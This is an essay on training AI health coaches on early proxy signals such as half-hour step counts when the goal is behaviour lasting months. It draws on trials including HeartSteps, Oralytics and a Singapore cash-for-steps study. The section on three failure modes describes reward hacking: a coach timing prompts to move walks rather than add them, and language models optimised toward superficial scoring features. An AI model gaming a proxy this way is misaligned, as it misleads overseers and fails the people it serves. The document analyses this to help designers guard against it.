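# Training AI coaches on early signals when the goal is behaviour that lasts

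## Why AI coaches are trained on early signals

An AI health coach is a program meant to help people change everyday behaviour, for example to walk more, take medicine on time, brush their teeth properly or stop smoking. Most run on a phone, often with a wristband or connected toothbrush that records what the person did. Their makers usually want maintenance, meaning that the person keeps up the new behaviour for months, either during the coaching or after it stops. But a program that learns from experience needs feedback, and feedback about maintenance takes months to arrive. Designers therefore train coaches on early signals, such as the steps someone takes in the half hour after a message, and hope that these signals predict maintenance.

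The problem arises for two kinds of coach. One is the messaging coach, which chooses when to contact a person and what to send. An example is HeartSteps, a walking app that its researchers have redesigned and redeployed several times. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes another, Oralytics, which prompts dental patients shortly before their usual brushing times. The DIAMANTE trial, described in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, compared text messages that an algorithm chose with randomly chosen ones, and with an app alone, over 24 weeks.

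Conversational coaches are language models that talk with the person they coach. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) put one in an exercise app with weekly plans, activity charts and reminders. *Keepace.ai* (2026) describes a model that the fitness platform Keep built to write workout plans, answer questions about exercise and interpret training logs in Chinese.

### A walking coach, step by step

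A walking coach, for example, might run for six months. Every morning and evening, it either suggests a short walk or sends nothing. Its designers want the person to be walking more at the end than at the start.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trying them and recording the results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys its use with people, and the survey's terms apply to the walking coach. The state is the information the program has about the person at each decision, such as the time, the weather, yesterday's steps and how many suggestions it has sent lately. The action is to send a suggestion or not. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and in health apps it usually gives a probability. The coach might send a suggestion seven times in ten on a dry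 evening after an inactive day, and twice in ten on a wet morning.

After each action, the algorithm receives a reward, which is the number it is designed to maximise. Designers define the reward. In *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019), it was the logarithm of the person's step count over the next 30 minutes. The designers' other goals affect the algorithm only if they build them into the reward or the way the algorithm learns. If they want people to be walking in month six but reward only the next half-hour of steps, the algorithm promotes later walking only to the extent that those short-term steps lead to it.

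That half-hour step count is a proximal outcome, the near-term result that an intervention is meant to change directly. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with the distal outcome, which for HeartSteps is long-term physical activity. A conceptual model is supposed to connect the two through a chain of hypotheses: that the suggestion produces a short walk, that short walks become part of the day, and that the person ends up more active.

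The first link is fairly easy to test, because a coach can randomise the same person repeatedly in what is called a micro-randomised trial. At each decision point, the app randomly chooses whether to send a suggestion, using a set probability. Researchers then compare the half-hours that followed a suggestion with those that didn't. The first HeartSteps study did this with 37 sedentary adults five times a day for 42 days, giving up to 7,770 randomisations. Researchers could learn a good deal from these about the next 30 minutes and when a suggestion helps. But they would have had at most 37 people, and no untreated group, for judging whether anyone was still walking more the following year.

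What the algorithm does with its rewards depends on how far ahead it looks. A contextual bandit picks the action with the highest expected reward right now, given the state, and ignores any effect on later states. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which each action produces a reward and also changes the situation in which the next decision takes place. An algorithm that plans in an MDP tries to maximise a sum over time,

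$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0$ this is the bandit again. Gazi and colleagues give a handy conversion: the algorithm looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions ahead.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a suggestion adds 100 steps now but makes the person slightly tired of suggestions, so each of the next 30 decisions yields 5 fewer steps. The net effect is a loss of 50 steps. The bandit sends the suggestion because it counts only the immediate gain. An MDP planner with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ values the later losses at about 43 steps, so it sends the suggestion too. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it values them at about 129 steps and does not send it. A designer can therefore adopt the more sophisticated model and still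 get the bandit's behaviour by choosing the wrong discount factor. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) points out that mobile health offers little empirical or practical guidance for choosing it.

### 360 decisions and one outcome

The walking coach makes two decisions a day, or about 360 per person over six months, and obtains one six-month outcome for each person. The discount factor $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.997 for the coach to look that far ahead. A good outcome also gives almost no information about which decisions contributed to it.

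The six-month outcome also arrives after the coach has made its last decision for that person. In principle it could still help the next person, but recruitment schedules make that difficult. Oralytics enrolled its participants over about 20 weeks. A walking coach that recruited at the same pace would enrol everyone about six weeks before the first six-month outcome came in.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes an algorithm with a deliberately slower reward. Liu, Cho and colleagues designed it for ADAPT, a forthcoming trial in which 75 people are due to receive activity suggestions for 36 weeks. The algorithm makes a decision twice a day from Monday to Saturday, and its reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how the person feels about being active. Each reward therefore covers 12 decisions, compared with 360 for the walking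 coach's final outcome. Even with 12, Liu and colleagues count dividing the credit among decisions as one of their main technical difficulties.

### What pushes designers towards early signals

Health trials are small. ADAPT plans for 75 people, and Oralytics had 79, with 140 decisions each. Suppose the walking coach has 100 users, and its designers assign 50 to each of two policies to see which leaves people walking more at six months. If people's average daily steps have a standard deviation of 3,000, the standard error of the comparison is 600 steps a day, so it would probably not detect a real gain of 500. The same 100 people supply 36,000 half-hours. If step counts in those half-hours have a standard deviation of 500, and a coin toss decides whether to send each suggestion, the standard error of a suggestion's average effect is about 5 steps (treating the half-hours as independent, which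 understates the error a bit). Because the same users give a much more precise estimate of the early effect, a designer needs a strong reason to give up the early signal.

Noisy data makes planning for the long term even harder. Liao and colleagues note that wristbands count stray hand movements as steps and that sensors miss most of what happens in someone's day. An algorithm that plans far ahead adds up many noisy quantities, so its estimates vary widely and it learns slowly. Users who get poor suggestions in the meantime may leave. An algorithm that considers only the immediate reward learns faster, but Liao and colleagues say it may send too many suggestions, because their benefit comes at once and the annoyance later.

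Developers also have limited time to run experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects knowledge from 26 experts, most of them from large online platforms. Experiments on these platforms typically last from three days to three months, and one survey of 13 organisations found that most ran for two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over a quarter or a year. The paper's standard problem is to predict daily active users six months ahead from seven days of clicks, likes and return visits, and the researchers expect a similar problem when developers change a chatbot's model or instructions. Clinical trials are slower but also have deadlines. The Oralytics trial followed each person for 70 days, and its team had to register the algorithm in advance and could not easily fix it partway through.

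The platform experts largely agreed that it is rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. That is evidence in favour of early signals, and a designer should probably start from it. But it concerns measures like daily active users, and a person can use a walking app every day without walking much.

### Three ways an early signal can fail

If an AI coach improves the early signal but not the later behaviour, its designer has at least three possible faults to look for, each with a different fix.

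**The measurement is wrong.** The recorded steps differ from the steps the person took. Random error, such as the wristband counting hand movements as steps, mostly slows learning. Error that depends on the coach's actions is worse. DIAMANTE counted steps with the participant's phone. If a walking coach does the same, and its messages lead people to pocket a phone they would otherwise have left on the desk, recorded steps go up even though people walk no more than before. The algorithm then learns to send more messages. A better sensor or a spot check against a second one fixes this.

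**An early signal can be measured accurately without causing the later outcome.** Sigerson and colleagues give the usual reason: people who are active on a platform in the short run also stay longer, partly because of traits such as having free time. A walking coach rewarded for app openings would have the same problem. People with free time both open the app and go for walks, so openings predict walking in the logs, but persuading a busy person to open the app does not give that person more time. Jörke and colleagues' four-week study of 54 people is consistent with this. Participants with the language-model coach spent more than five times as long in the app as those without it, yet their wearables showed no clear advantage in activity. The study was too small and short to settle the matter, and participants with the coach did report enjoying exercise more, which may affect later behaviour.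 More data of the same kind will not expose this fault. Exposing it requires experiments that follow people long enough to check the surrogacy condition, which is that once the early measure and a person's starting characteristics are known, also knowing whether the person received the treatment does not help predict the later outcome.

**The signal predicts the outcome until a system optimises it.** Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make this precise. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ the proxy that stands in for it, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ a base policy, meaning whatever ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind or in the data. The proxy is a reasonable one if it has a positive correlation with $R$ over the states and actions that occur under $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Reward hacking is what happens when an algorithm maximises $\tilde{R}$ and ends with a policy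 $\pi$ for which

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R),$$

where $J$ is the average discounted reward. In words, the system pursued a sensible proxy and did worse on the real goal than if it had left things alone. Laidlaw and colleagues found the pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in the training of language models on human feedback.

A walking coach trained on steps in the half hour after a suggestion could learn to shift walks instead of adding them. In a pilot where a coin toss decides whether to send each suggestion, most of the extra steps in that half hour add to the person's total, and people who respond that way go on to walk more. An algorithm is then trained to find the moments with the biggest half-hour increase. Some of these will be evenings when the person was going to walk the dog at seven anyway, and a suggestion at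 six moves the walk into the half hour being counted. Such evenings were too rare in the pilot to spoil the correlation, but the trained policy selects them more often. Every half-hour count is accurate, but the person walks no more than before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of answer that the scoring system has rarely encountered and that score well because of superficial features.

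The correlation between an early signal and lasting behaviour can also break down because the coaching worked. LowSalt4Life 2, an app for people with high blood pressure, sends reminders when someone arrives at a grocery store or restaurant. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team chose the algorithm's reward. They had no practical way to observe whether the person then chose low-salt food, so they rewarded the algorithm when the person opened the app within 30 minutes. They argue that this is a good proxy in the first months. By the last month, someone who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and the algorithm records a failure when they don't open it. The team therefore expected the algorithm to send fewer reminders than ideal late in the study, but accepted this because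 people tire of reminders anyway.

A designer who suspects this third fault has to either keep the trained policy close to the behaviour used to check the proxy, or check the proxy again under the new policy.

### What deployed coaches use as reward

Liu and colleagues report that most deployed messaging coaches are contextual bandits with fairly proximal outcomes. The better-documented ones also account for later effects. Gazi and colleagues describe how, for the second and third HeartSteps deployments, the team fitted one Markov decision process to all the data from the first study, used it to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state, and added that estimate to the half-hour step count. The algorithm on the phone was still a bandit and learned quickly, but its reward included a rough estimate of later effects. That estimate was probably somewhat off for the new users, who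 had raised blood pressure, because it came from healthy sedentary adults. Gazi and colleagues consider this error acceptable because the method reduces noise.

| Coach | When it acts | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, second and third deployments | Five times a day | Log of steps in the next 30 minutes, plus an estimate of later effects | Gazi and colleagues |
| Oralytics | Twice a day for 70 days | Brushing quality, plus an approximation of later effects | Trella and colleagues |
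| LowSalt4Life 2 | On arrival at a shop or restaurant, about 2–4 times a week | Whether the person opens the app within 30 minutes | Gonzalez and colleagues |
| ADAPT (planned) | Twice a day, Monday to Saturday, for 36 weeks | Weekly score for feelings about being active | Liu and colleagues |

Conversational coaches are further from the goal. Keep's model learned from about 200,000 example answers and then from about 4,000 preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same request with one marked as better. The better reply was the one that scored higher on a rubric, which covers sensible criteria for a workout plan, such as safety, completeness and scientific accuracy. The choice between replies doesn't take into account whether anybody followed the plan, either that week or six months later. Gazi and colleagues found the same gap in the language-model coaches and tutors they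 surveyed, which personalise well but don't yet use the model's reasoning to optimise a long-term outcome.

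## Defining and measuring behaviour that lasts

To judge whether a reward predicts lasting behaviour, a designer first has to define lasting behaviour. For the walking coach, "walking more at six months" doesn't specify how much more, averaged over how long, how many bad weeks are allowed, or whether the coach is still sending suggestions at that point. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Rhodes and Sui (2021), in *Physical Activity Maintenance*, reviewed 20 theories and conceptual papers on exercise and concluded that none explicitly defines what maintenance consists of.

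### Two policies and several winners

Suppose a designer compares two policies for an exercise coach over 26 weeks (the numbers are invented). Under policy A, people do 150 active minutes a week for 12 weeks and then 60 a week for the next 14. Under policy B, they do 110 a week throughout.

| Target | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes by week 12 | 1,800 | 1,320 | A |
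| Total minutes by week 26 | 2,640 | 2,860 | B |
| Minutes in week 26 | 60 | 110 | B |
| Weeks with at least 150 minutes | 12 | 0 | A |
| Weeks with at least 100 minutes | 12 | 26 | B |

A 12-week trial would choose A by a wide margin. B's total overtakes A's only in week 22.

The level at a date, such as minutes in week 26, is the natural target if the designer mainly cares about what happens afterwards, because it is the best guide to week 27. But it rests on a short, noisy stretch of data and doesn't count A's 12 good weeks. The total over a period does count them, which makes sense if every session does some good. Time until relapse needs a threshold. If relapse means falling below 100 minutes, A's users relapse in week 13 and B's never do. If the threshold is 150 minutes, a common health guideline, B's users never reach it, so they can't relapse.

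The discount factor can also change whether A or B ranks higher. With a weekly factor of 0.95, an algorithm calculates a discounted value of about 1,711 minutes for A and 1,620 for B, so it ranks A higher even though B has the higher 26-week total. B ranks higher only when the factor is above roughly 0.97.

### With the coach or without it

The meaning of B's 110 minutes in week 26 depends on whether coaching has stopped. If it stopped at week 12, people have kept exercising by themselves for 14 weeks. If the coach is still sending messages, the figure shows only that people still exercise while they receive them. That may be enough, as when an app reminds someone to take a medicine for years and nobody needs to wean them off the reminders. But a designer who wants people to manage alone has to switch the coaching off and measure again.

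Many programmes fall in between. *The Impact of Education Level on Weight Loss* (Shahin, Olesen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Danish programme in which human coaches wrote to participants weekly for six months, monthly for the next six, and every three months in the second year. The 24-month results therefore come from people who were still receiving light coaching.

*Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much of a digital programme's effect on exercise remains after it ends. It covers randomised studies of adults in which the programme ran mainly through an app, website, text messages or a tracker, and the comparison group did not get it. Each study had to measure activity when the programme ended and at least once later. Seventeen studies with 8,990 participants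 qualified, and 13 of them had usable data for the main analysis. The review measures the effect as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

| When researchers measured activity | Studies | Pooled effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of programme | 9 | 0.14 | 0.001 to 0.281 |
| Up to 3 months later | 8 | 0.16 | −0.012 to 0.333 |
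| Over 3 and up to 6 months later | 3 | 0.15 | −0.039 to 0.336 |
| More than 6 months later | 5 | 0.13 | −0.002 to 0.264 |
| Longest follow-up in each study | 13 | 0.13 | −0.010 to 0.260 |

These effects are small. If daily steps had a standard deviation of 3,000, as in the earlier walking example, 0.13 would be about 390 steps a day. (Zeng and colleagues make no such conversion, because the studies measured activity in too many different ways.)

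Only the effect at the end of the programme is statistically significant, but the table doesn't show that the benefit then disappears. The lower end of the interval is 0.001 at the end of the programme and −0.002 more than six months later, which is hardly a difference. The table doesn't show that the benefit lasts either, because different studies contribute to different rows. When Zeng and colleagues estimated the trend across the follow-up measurements alone, they found a decline of 0.01 a month ($p$ = 0.196). A decline of that size would remove nearly the whole effect over a year, but the data are also compatible with no decline.

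Another difficulty is that some of these effects "after the programme" may have been measured while people still had part of the coach. Zeng and colleagues counted a programme as over when its scheduled active delivery stopped, but the trials often left unclear whether people could still open the app, see their step counts or receive automatic reminders. *Digital tools to support the maintenance of physical activity*, a review of 34 studies in people with long-term conditions, found better reporting. In 18 studies people had no access afterwards, in 10 they had access to a reduced version, and 6 were unclear. A trial of an AI coach could avoid the problem by recording the date each function stopped.

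### Six months, and how many bad weeks

Exercise researchers usually count a behaviour change as lasting if people stay regularly active for at least six months after the intervention, according to *Maintaining or Losing Intervention-Induced Health-Related Behavior Change* (Skarin, Wästlund and Gustafsson, 2021). Trials often take their final measurements at other times. In the review of people with long-term conditions, these most often came nine or three months after the programme.

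Rhodes and Sui report the standard criticism that a fixed period is arbitrary and ignores differences between people. Six months still has some support. In early studies they cite, more than half of the people starting an exercise programme dropped out within that time, so an earlier measurement would miss many of the dropouts. The case for six months is stronger for smoking. *Durability of Abstinence After Completing a Comprehensive Digital Smoking Cessation Program* cites a study of 2,431 smokers in which the relapse rate fell below 20% after six months of abstinence and cumulative relapse levelled off. These sources do not establish a similar plateau for exercise.

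The starting point of the six months also matters. Smoking researchers often count from the day the person quits, and treatment may continue for part of that time. Exercise researchers who follow the usual criterion count from the end of the programme. An AI coach that runs for six months can therefore meet a six-month target on its last day under the smoking convention, but under the exercise convention the measurement is due six months later.

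The required level of activity can change the answer even more. *Exploring boundary conditions of physical activity maintenance* (Baretta, Chevance and colleagues, 2025) analysed six months of daily wristband data from 350 young adults in a weight-loss trial, all of whom intended to do at least 150 active minutes a week. For the 300 who already did more than that at the start, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's activity and checked whether it ever fell below a threshold. When the curve could bend every 7 days, 22.7% of these people stayed above 150 minutes throughout. When it could bend only every 56 days, 77.7% did, because the smoother curve ignored short lapses.

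Changing the threshold had a similar effect. With the smoothest curve, 15% of the group ended the six months below 150 minutes, but 68% ended below their own first-week level. That level may have been unusually high, since people often make an effort when they join a study. *Prevalence of Physical Activity Maintenance Across a 12-Month Study* (Dunton, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied three settings in smartwatch data from 173 young adults: the activity threshold, how long a person had to stay above it, and how long they could fall below it. Changing the threshold affected the results most.

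Smoking researchers have gone further in agreeing on rules. *Outcome criteria in smoking cessation trials* (2005) proposed the Russell Standard, which allows up to five cigarettes over 6 or 12 months and requires a biochemical test at the end. *Defining and Measuring Abstinence in Clinical Trials of Smoking Cessation Interventions* (2020) recommends measuring, at several dates, both whether the person is abstinent at that point and whether they have been abstinent for a prolonged period. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of a Smoking Cessation Intervention* defines relapse as seven consecutive days of smoking, or any smoking in each of two consecutive weeks.

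Exercise has no obvious equivalent, because a week without it may just mean the person had flu. The designer of an exercise coach has to choose a threshold, an averaging period and an allowance for lapses. It seems sensible to fix these before seeing any results, and then check whether the better policy is still better under a few other reasonable choices.

### People who vanish

All of these targets depend on still being able to measure the person at the end. Damschroder, Buis and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Adding Telephone-Based Brief Coaching to an mHealth App (Stay Strong)*, gave 357 US veterans a wristband and an app for 12 months. Half also got automated messages, weekly goals and up to three phone calls from a human coach. The share of participants uploading wristband data fell from 88.8% at three months to 64.4% at six months and 35.6% at 12 months. The trial found no difference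 in activity between the groups at six or 12 months, but most of the 12-month data were missing.

The missing veterans may have been less active than the rest, since someone who has given up exercising has little reason to upload a record of it. But uploading meant plugging a small receiver into a computer, and some active people probably stopped because it was a nuisance. Coaching also affected who remained. At six months, 68.5% of the coached group were uploading, against 60.3% of the others. If the extra people it retained were relatively inactive, they lowered the coached group's average and made coaching look less effective than it was.

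A learning algorithm that ignores users with missing data can favour the worse coach. Suppose two coaches have 100 users each. At six months, the first has data from 80 users, who average 100 active minutes a week, and the second has data from 50, who average 120. The algorithm would favour the second coach. But if the missing users in both groups average 40 minutes, the true averages are 88 for the first coach and 80 for the second. The second coach is better only if the missing users in both groups average more than about 67 minutes, and the recorded data can't show whether they do.

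The Russell Standard counts people as smokers if researchers can't determine their final status, unless they have died or moved to an untraceable address. This removes a programme's incentive to lose track of people who fail to quit, though it penalises a programme whose successful quitters don't reply. Some researchers report results using several methods of handling missing data. *Does living near a tobacco retailer impact the efficacy of smoking cessation* bases its main result on people with complete data, then repeats the analysis counting missing people as smokers, and then again using multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values predicted from the recorded data.

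Counting a missing person as doing zero minutes of exercise would usually be too harsh. Damschroder and colleagues instead repeated their analysis with more weight on participants whose background made them likely to go missing, and again found no difference between the groups. This weighting helps if the recorded background explains why people leave, but it can't distinguish between two veterans of the same age, income and health if one of them quit exercising in month four. In the Danish programme, 59.8% of participants missed the 24-month visit. Shahin and colleagues found that those who missed it resembled those who attended in education and other socioeconomic characteristics, which is mildly reassuring but only weak evidence about their body weight.

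When data are missing, a second source is more useful than a more sophisticated statistical adjustment. Most of the veterans did not upload readings from their scales, so Damschroder and colleagues took weights from medical records, which had fewer gaps. The designer of a walking coach could arrange a second source in advance, perhaps by paying everyone to wear a wristband for one final week, whether or not they still use the app.

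### What might carry behaviour forward

Waiting six months and then tracking down people who have dropped out of contact is slow, so designers would like to measure whatever makes behaviour last while the behaviour is still forming. *Theoretical explanations for maintenance of behaviour change* (Kwasnicka, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2016) collected hypotheses from 100 theories and sorted them into five groups: motives, self-regulation, psychological and physical resources, habit, and surroundings. The review shows what theorists expect but doesn't estimate how much each factor matters, and agreement among theories that borrow from one another is weak evidence. Four of the proposed factors are of particular interest for an AI coach.

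A habit is an automatic response to a cue, such as going for a walk because lunch is over. In theory it lasts because it needs little effort, even on days when motivation is low. Rhodes and Sui caution that exercise never becomes fully automatic, since people still have to plan, prepare and set out. Habits also depend on a person's surroundings, so a new job can break one. With an AI coach, the cue might be the coach's own message. A user could then score high on a habit questionnaire during coaching but stop walking when the messages end.

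Intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake. Many people start exercising because a doctor or a partner wants them to, and self-determination theory predicts that they are more likely to continue if they come to want it themselves. This prediction is about the kind of motivation, which a question like "How motivated are you?" does not measure. Someone exercising to win a bet can honestly answer "very".

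There is some direct evidence on whether confidence predicts lasting change, and most of it is discouraging. Skarin and colleagues followed women who had paid about $650 for a three-month programme at Swedish gyms. The women's levels of confidence, expectation and motivation did not, by themselves, predict who kept up the change afterwards. But only 22 women completed the questionnaires before and after the programme, and only 13 had body measurements six months later. With 13 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a useful relationship. There is another hint in the veterans' trial, where the average score on a questionnaire about people's knowledge, skills and confidence in managing their health stayed near 70 out of 100 all year while recorded activity fell. The questionnaire was about health in general, though, and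 the people who answered it were not exactly those who uploaded data.

How the activity feels is perhaps the most attractive early signal, because people feel it at once and can report it the same day. Several of the theories Kwasnicka and colleagues reviewed predict that immediate enjoyment sustains behaviour better than the distant prospect of good health. Others stress satisfaction with results, which takes longer to develop. The planned ADAPT trial relies on the first idea, using people's feelings about being active as the reward for its algorithm.

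Rhodes and Sui propose a way to test whether a factor such as habit helps maintain a behaviour. They define maintenance as a shift in what drives the behaviour, towards factors that make it feel less effortful, whether or not coaching has ended. If habit is one of these factors, its strength should change as people repeat the activity, and its effect on how active they are should grow over time. A factor that matters equally in week 2 and week 40 is a general influence on exercise, and one whose effect shrinks mainly helps people start. The test requires repeated measurements over months, and even a factor that passes could be a by-product of exercising. For example, people may feel confident because they have already exercised for half a year. Only a randomised experiment with a long follow-up could rule that out.

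## Early gains that faded or reversed

Long randomised trials are expensive, so researchers don't often measure early and late effects in the same groups, but enough have done so to give an idea of what usually happens. An effect fades if it shrinks but keeps its sign, and reverses if the group that was ahead early on is behind later. If the effect fades, a designer who relied on the early result still picked the better option but overestimated its benefit, whereas a reversal means they picked the worse option.

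### Gains that faded after the programme

In the largest health study of this kind, Katherine Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to a control group or to one of 53 four-week programmes, which combined messages with small rewards. According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, 45% of the programmes raised gym visits during the four weeks. The researchers followed visits for ten more weeks, and Nature Asia reports that only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after they ended.

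These percentages are based on which results were statistically significant, so they don't show how much the effects shrank. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, notes that most programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants, and calculates that groups of about that size are large enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.32 visits a week. The successful programmes added between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week to an average of 1.48. A programme that added 0.3 during the four weeks and 0.15 afterwards could easily lose statistical significance even though half its benefit remained. The 8%, about four programmes, could also overstate how many had lasting effects. If none of the 53 did, one or two would still be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance.

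In a trial that paid people for reaching a daily activity goal, the gains over the control group shrank or all but disappeared after the payments ended. The most effective scheme framed the money as a loss, so people forfeited some whenever they missed the goal. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Certain financial incentive programs may promote increased physical activity* (2016), the share reaching the goal during the 13 weeks of payment was 45% in that group and 30% in the control group. In the follow-up period, the figures were 30% and 24%. The share fell from 35% to 25% among people who earned money for each success, and from 36% to 23% among those who entered a lottery, leaving both groups at about the same level as the control group.

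Gains from digital support have faded in much the same way. In the Evident 3 trial, overweight people used an app and a smart band. *Long-term Effectiveness of a Smartphone App Combined With a Smart Band* reports that they had lost about 2% of their weight after three months but had not sustained the improvement at 12 months, when they no longer had the devices. The effect of prompts can fade much faster. *Impact of remote patient monitoring on clinical outcomes* describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 67 overweight people all wore an activity tracker. Some also received three text prompts a day, which slightly increased their activity for one week.

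The IDEA trial probably does not show an early gain that reversed. Its researchers put young adults on a weight-loss programme and gave one group wearable devices six months in. By 24 months, that group had lost 2.4 kg less than the group without devices (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.7). 2 Minute Medicine's *Wearable technology does not improve weight loss when added to behavioral intervention* (2016) reports no difference at six months, before anyone had a device, and a significant disadvantage for the device group at 12 and 18 months. No measurement shows an early gain, and a trial that ended six months after the devices were introduced would have found an effect in the same direction. The groups did not differ significantly in physical activity, so the trial is evidence about weight more than about exercise.

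### Cash for steps in Singapore

The closest thing to a reversal in these health trials comes from *Effectiveness of activity trackers with and without incentives to increase physical activity* (Finkelstein, Haaland and colleagues, 2016). The trial randomly assigned 800 employees in Singapore, most with desk jobs, to four groups. One was a control group, and the other three received a Fitbit step counter. For six months, people in the cash group could also earn S$15 in any week with at least 50,000 steps, or S$30 with at least 70,000. The charity group could earn the same amounts for a charity of their choice, and the last group had only the Fitbit.

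The main outcome was weekly minutes of moderate or vigorous activity in bouts of at least ten minutes. Participants wore a separate, sealed device for a week at the start, at six months (when payment ended) and at 12 months.

| Cash group compared with | Measure | At 6 months (95% CI) | At 12 months (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Active minutes a week | +29 (10 to 47) | +15 (−5 to 34) |
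| Fitbit alone | Active minutes a week | +13 (−6 to 31) | −23 (−42 to −4) |
| Control | Steps a day | +1,050 (600 to 1,490) | +500 (50 to 960) |
| Fitbit alone | Steps a day | +700 (260 to 1,150) | +60 (−400 to 510) |

The effect of cash faded compared with the control group. Compared with the Fitbit alone, it reversed only in active minutes. The advantage in steps, which people were paid for, disappeared but did not turn negative. The early lead of 13 active minutes was not statistically significant, so by a strict standard even that reversal is incomplete. The swing from +13 to −23 minutes is stronger evidence, at about 2.7 standard errors if the two measurements are independent, but it is one of many comparisons in the trial.

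Medicine Matters simplified the result when it reported that once the incentive stopped, activity fell below that of people who had never been offered one. The cash group did become less active than the Fitbit group, but the control group, which also had no incentive, was less active than the cash group at 12 months.

For a designer, the change in the order of the three programmes is more worrying than any single comparison. At six months, the gains over the control group were 29 minutes for cash, 21 for charity and 16 for the Fitbit alone. At 12 months they were 15, 32 and 37. All three programmes were ahead of the control group both times, but cash went from the largest gain to the smallest. The differences between the three at six months were small enough to be chance, so the early order may have meant little. A coach has to choose among possible actions, so it needs an early signal that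 ranks them correctly. A signal can correctly show whether each action helps or harms and still rank the actions in the wrong order.

A coach trained on the Fitbit's own data would have favoured cash even more strongly. Among people wearing the Fitbit, the cash group averaged 11,010 steps a day during the payment period and the Fitbit-only group 8,550. That gap of 2,460 steps compares with a gap of 700 measured by the sealed device at the six-month check. The two figures cover different periods, but people who are paid for recorded steps also have a reason to wear the Fitbit for more of the day. At six months, 88% of the cash group were still wearing it, compared with 62% of the other two groups. By month 12, only about 10% of each group still wore it.

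### Gym visits that continued after payment

Payment can have a more lasting effect than it did in Singapore. *Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) reports two experiments with university students. In Chicago, 80 of 120 students received $25 for going to the campus gym once, and 40 of them could then earn another $100 by going eight more times in four weeks. In the seven weeks after the payments ended, the eight-visit group averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the experiment. The control group's average fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

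Every participant in the other experiment, in San Diego, received the same $175 for attending three measurement sessions, so extra income couldn't explain a difference between groups. One group also had to visit the gym eight times in a month. Over the following 13 weeks, that group averaged 1.46 visits a week, up from 0.52, while the control group rose from 0.81 to 1.10.

Over 90% of the students in the eight-visit groups met the requirement of eight visits in a month, or about two a week. Some of the increase therefore disappeared once the requirement ended, but the rest was stable. In San Diego, weekly attendance fell by 0.010 visits each week, which is statistically indistinguishable from no decline. At that rate, the remaining gain would have taken 120 weeks to disappear.

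All of the gain came from students who had been going less than once a week. In the eight-visit groups, these students added 0.98 visits a week in Chicago and 1.20 in San Diego, and about half of them became regulars. Students who already went at least weekly made 0.07 fewer visits a week in Chicago and 0.20 fewer in San Diego.

The setting was favourable, since the gym was on campus and membership came with tuition. The records also stop at the end of the academic year. Another randomised trial, with 690 new members of a fitness facility, was less encouraging. An offer of $30 or $60 for nine visits in the first six weeks had only a small effect on attendance during those weeks and none afterwards. New members are probably keen already, and if the money hardly changed how often they went, it gave them little extra practice that could have become a habit.

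### Why effects shrink or turn negative

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and each implies a different pattern over time.

If a coach works because it is new, its effect should shrink while the coach is still running. Wang and colleagues' prompts, which worked for a week, fit this pattern, as do the HeartSteps suggestions, whose effect also weakened during the study. The Singapore Fitbit results fit only partly. People lost interest in wearing the device, but the activity gain in the Fitbit-only group grew from 16 to 37 minutes while most of the group stopped wearing it. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that people learned how active they were and then didn't need the device. Some of the growth may also be due to chance. If so, the cash group's deficit at 12 months is partly due to chance too, because it is measured against the Fitbit-only group.

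If an effect depends on the prompt or payment, it should last as long as the support continues, then drop to about the control group's level and no further. The payments for a daily goal roughly follow this pattern, as does Evident 3. But a trial that measures once at the end of a programme and once some months later can't distinguish dependence from novelty, because the decline may have begun before the support stopped. A coach that logs activity every day could distinguish them by comparing the weeks before and after its last message, provided people keep wearing the sensor.

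Crowding out would be worse for a designer than either of these. People who exercised because they enjoyed it or thought it was good for them may come to see exercise as something they do for money. When the money stops, they do less than if nobody had ever paid them. In a commentary on the Singapore trial, quoted in Medicine Matters, Courtney Monroe raised a version of this concern, that financial incentives might stifle the chance to develop intrinsic motivation.

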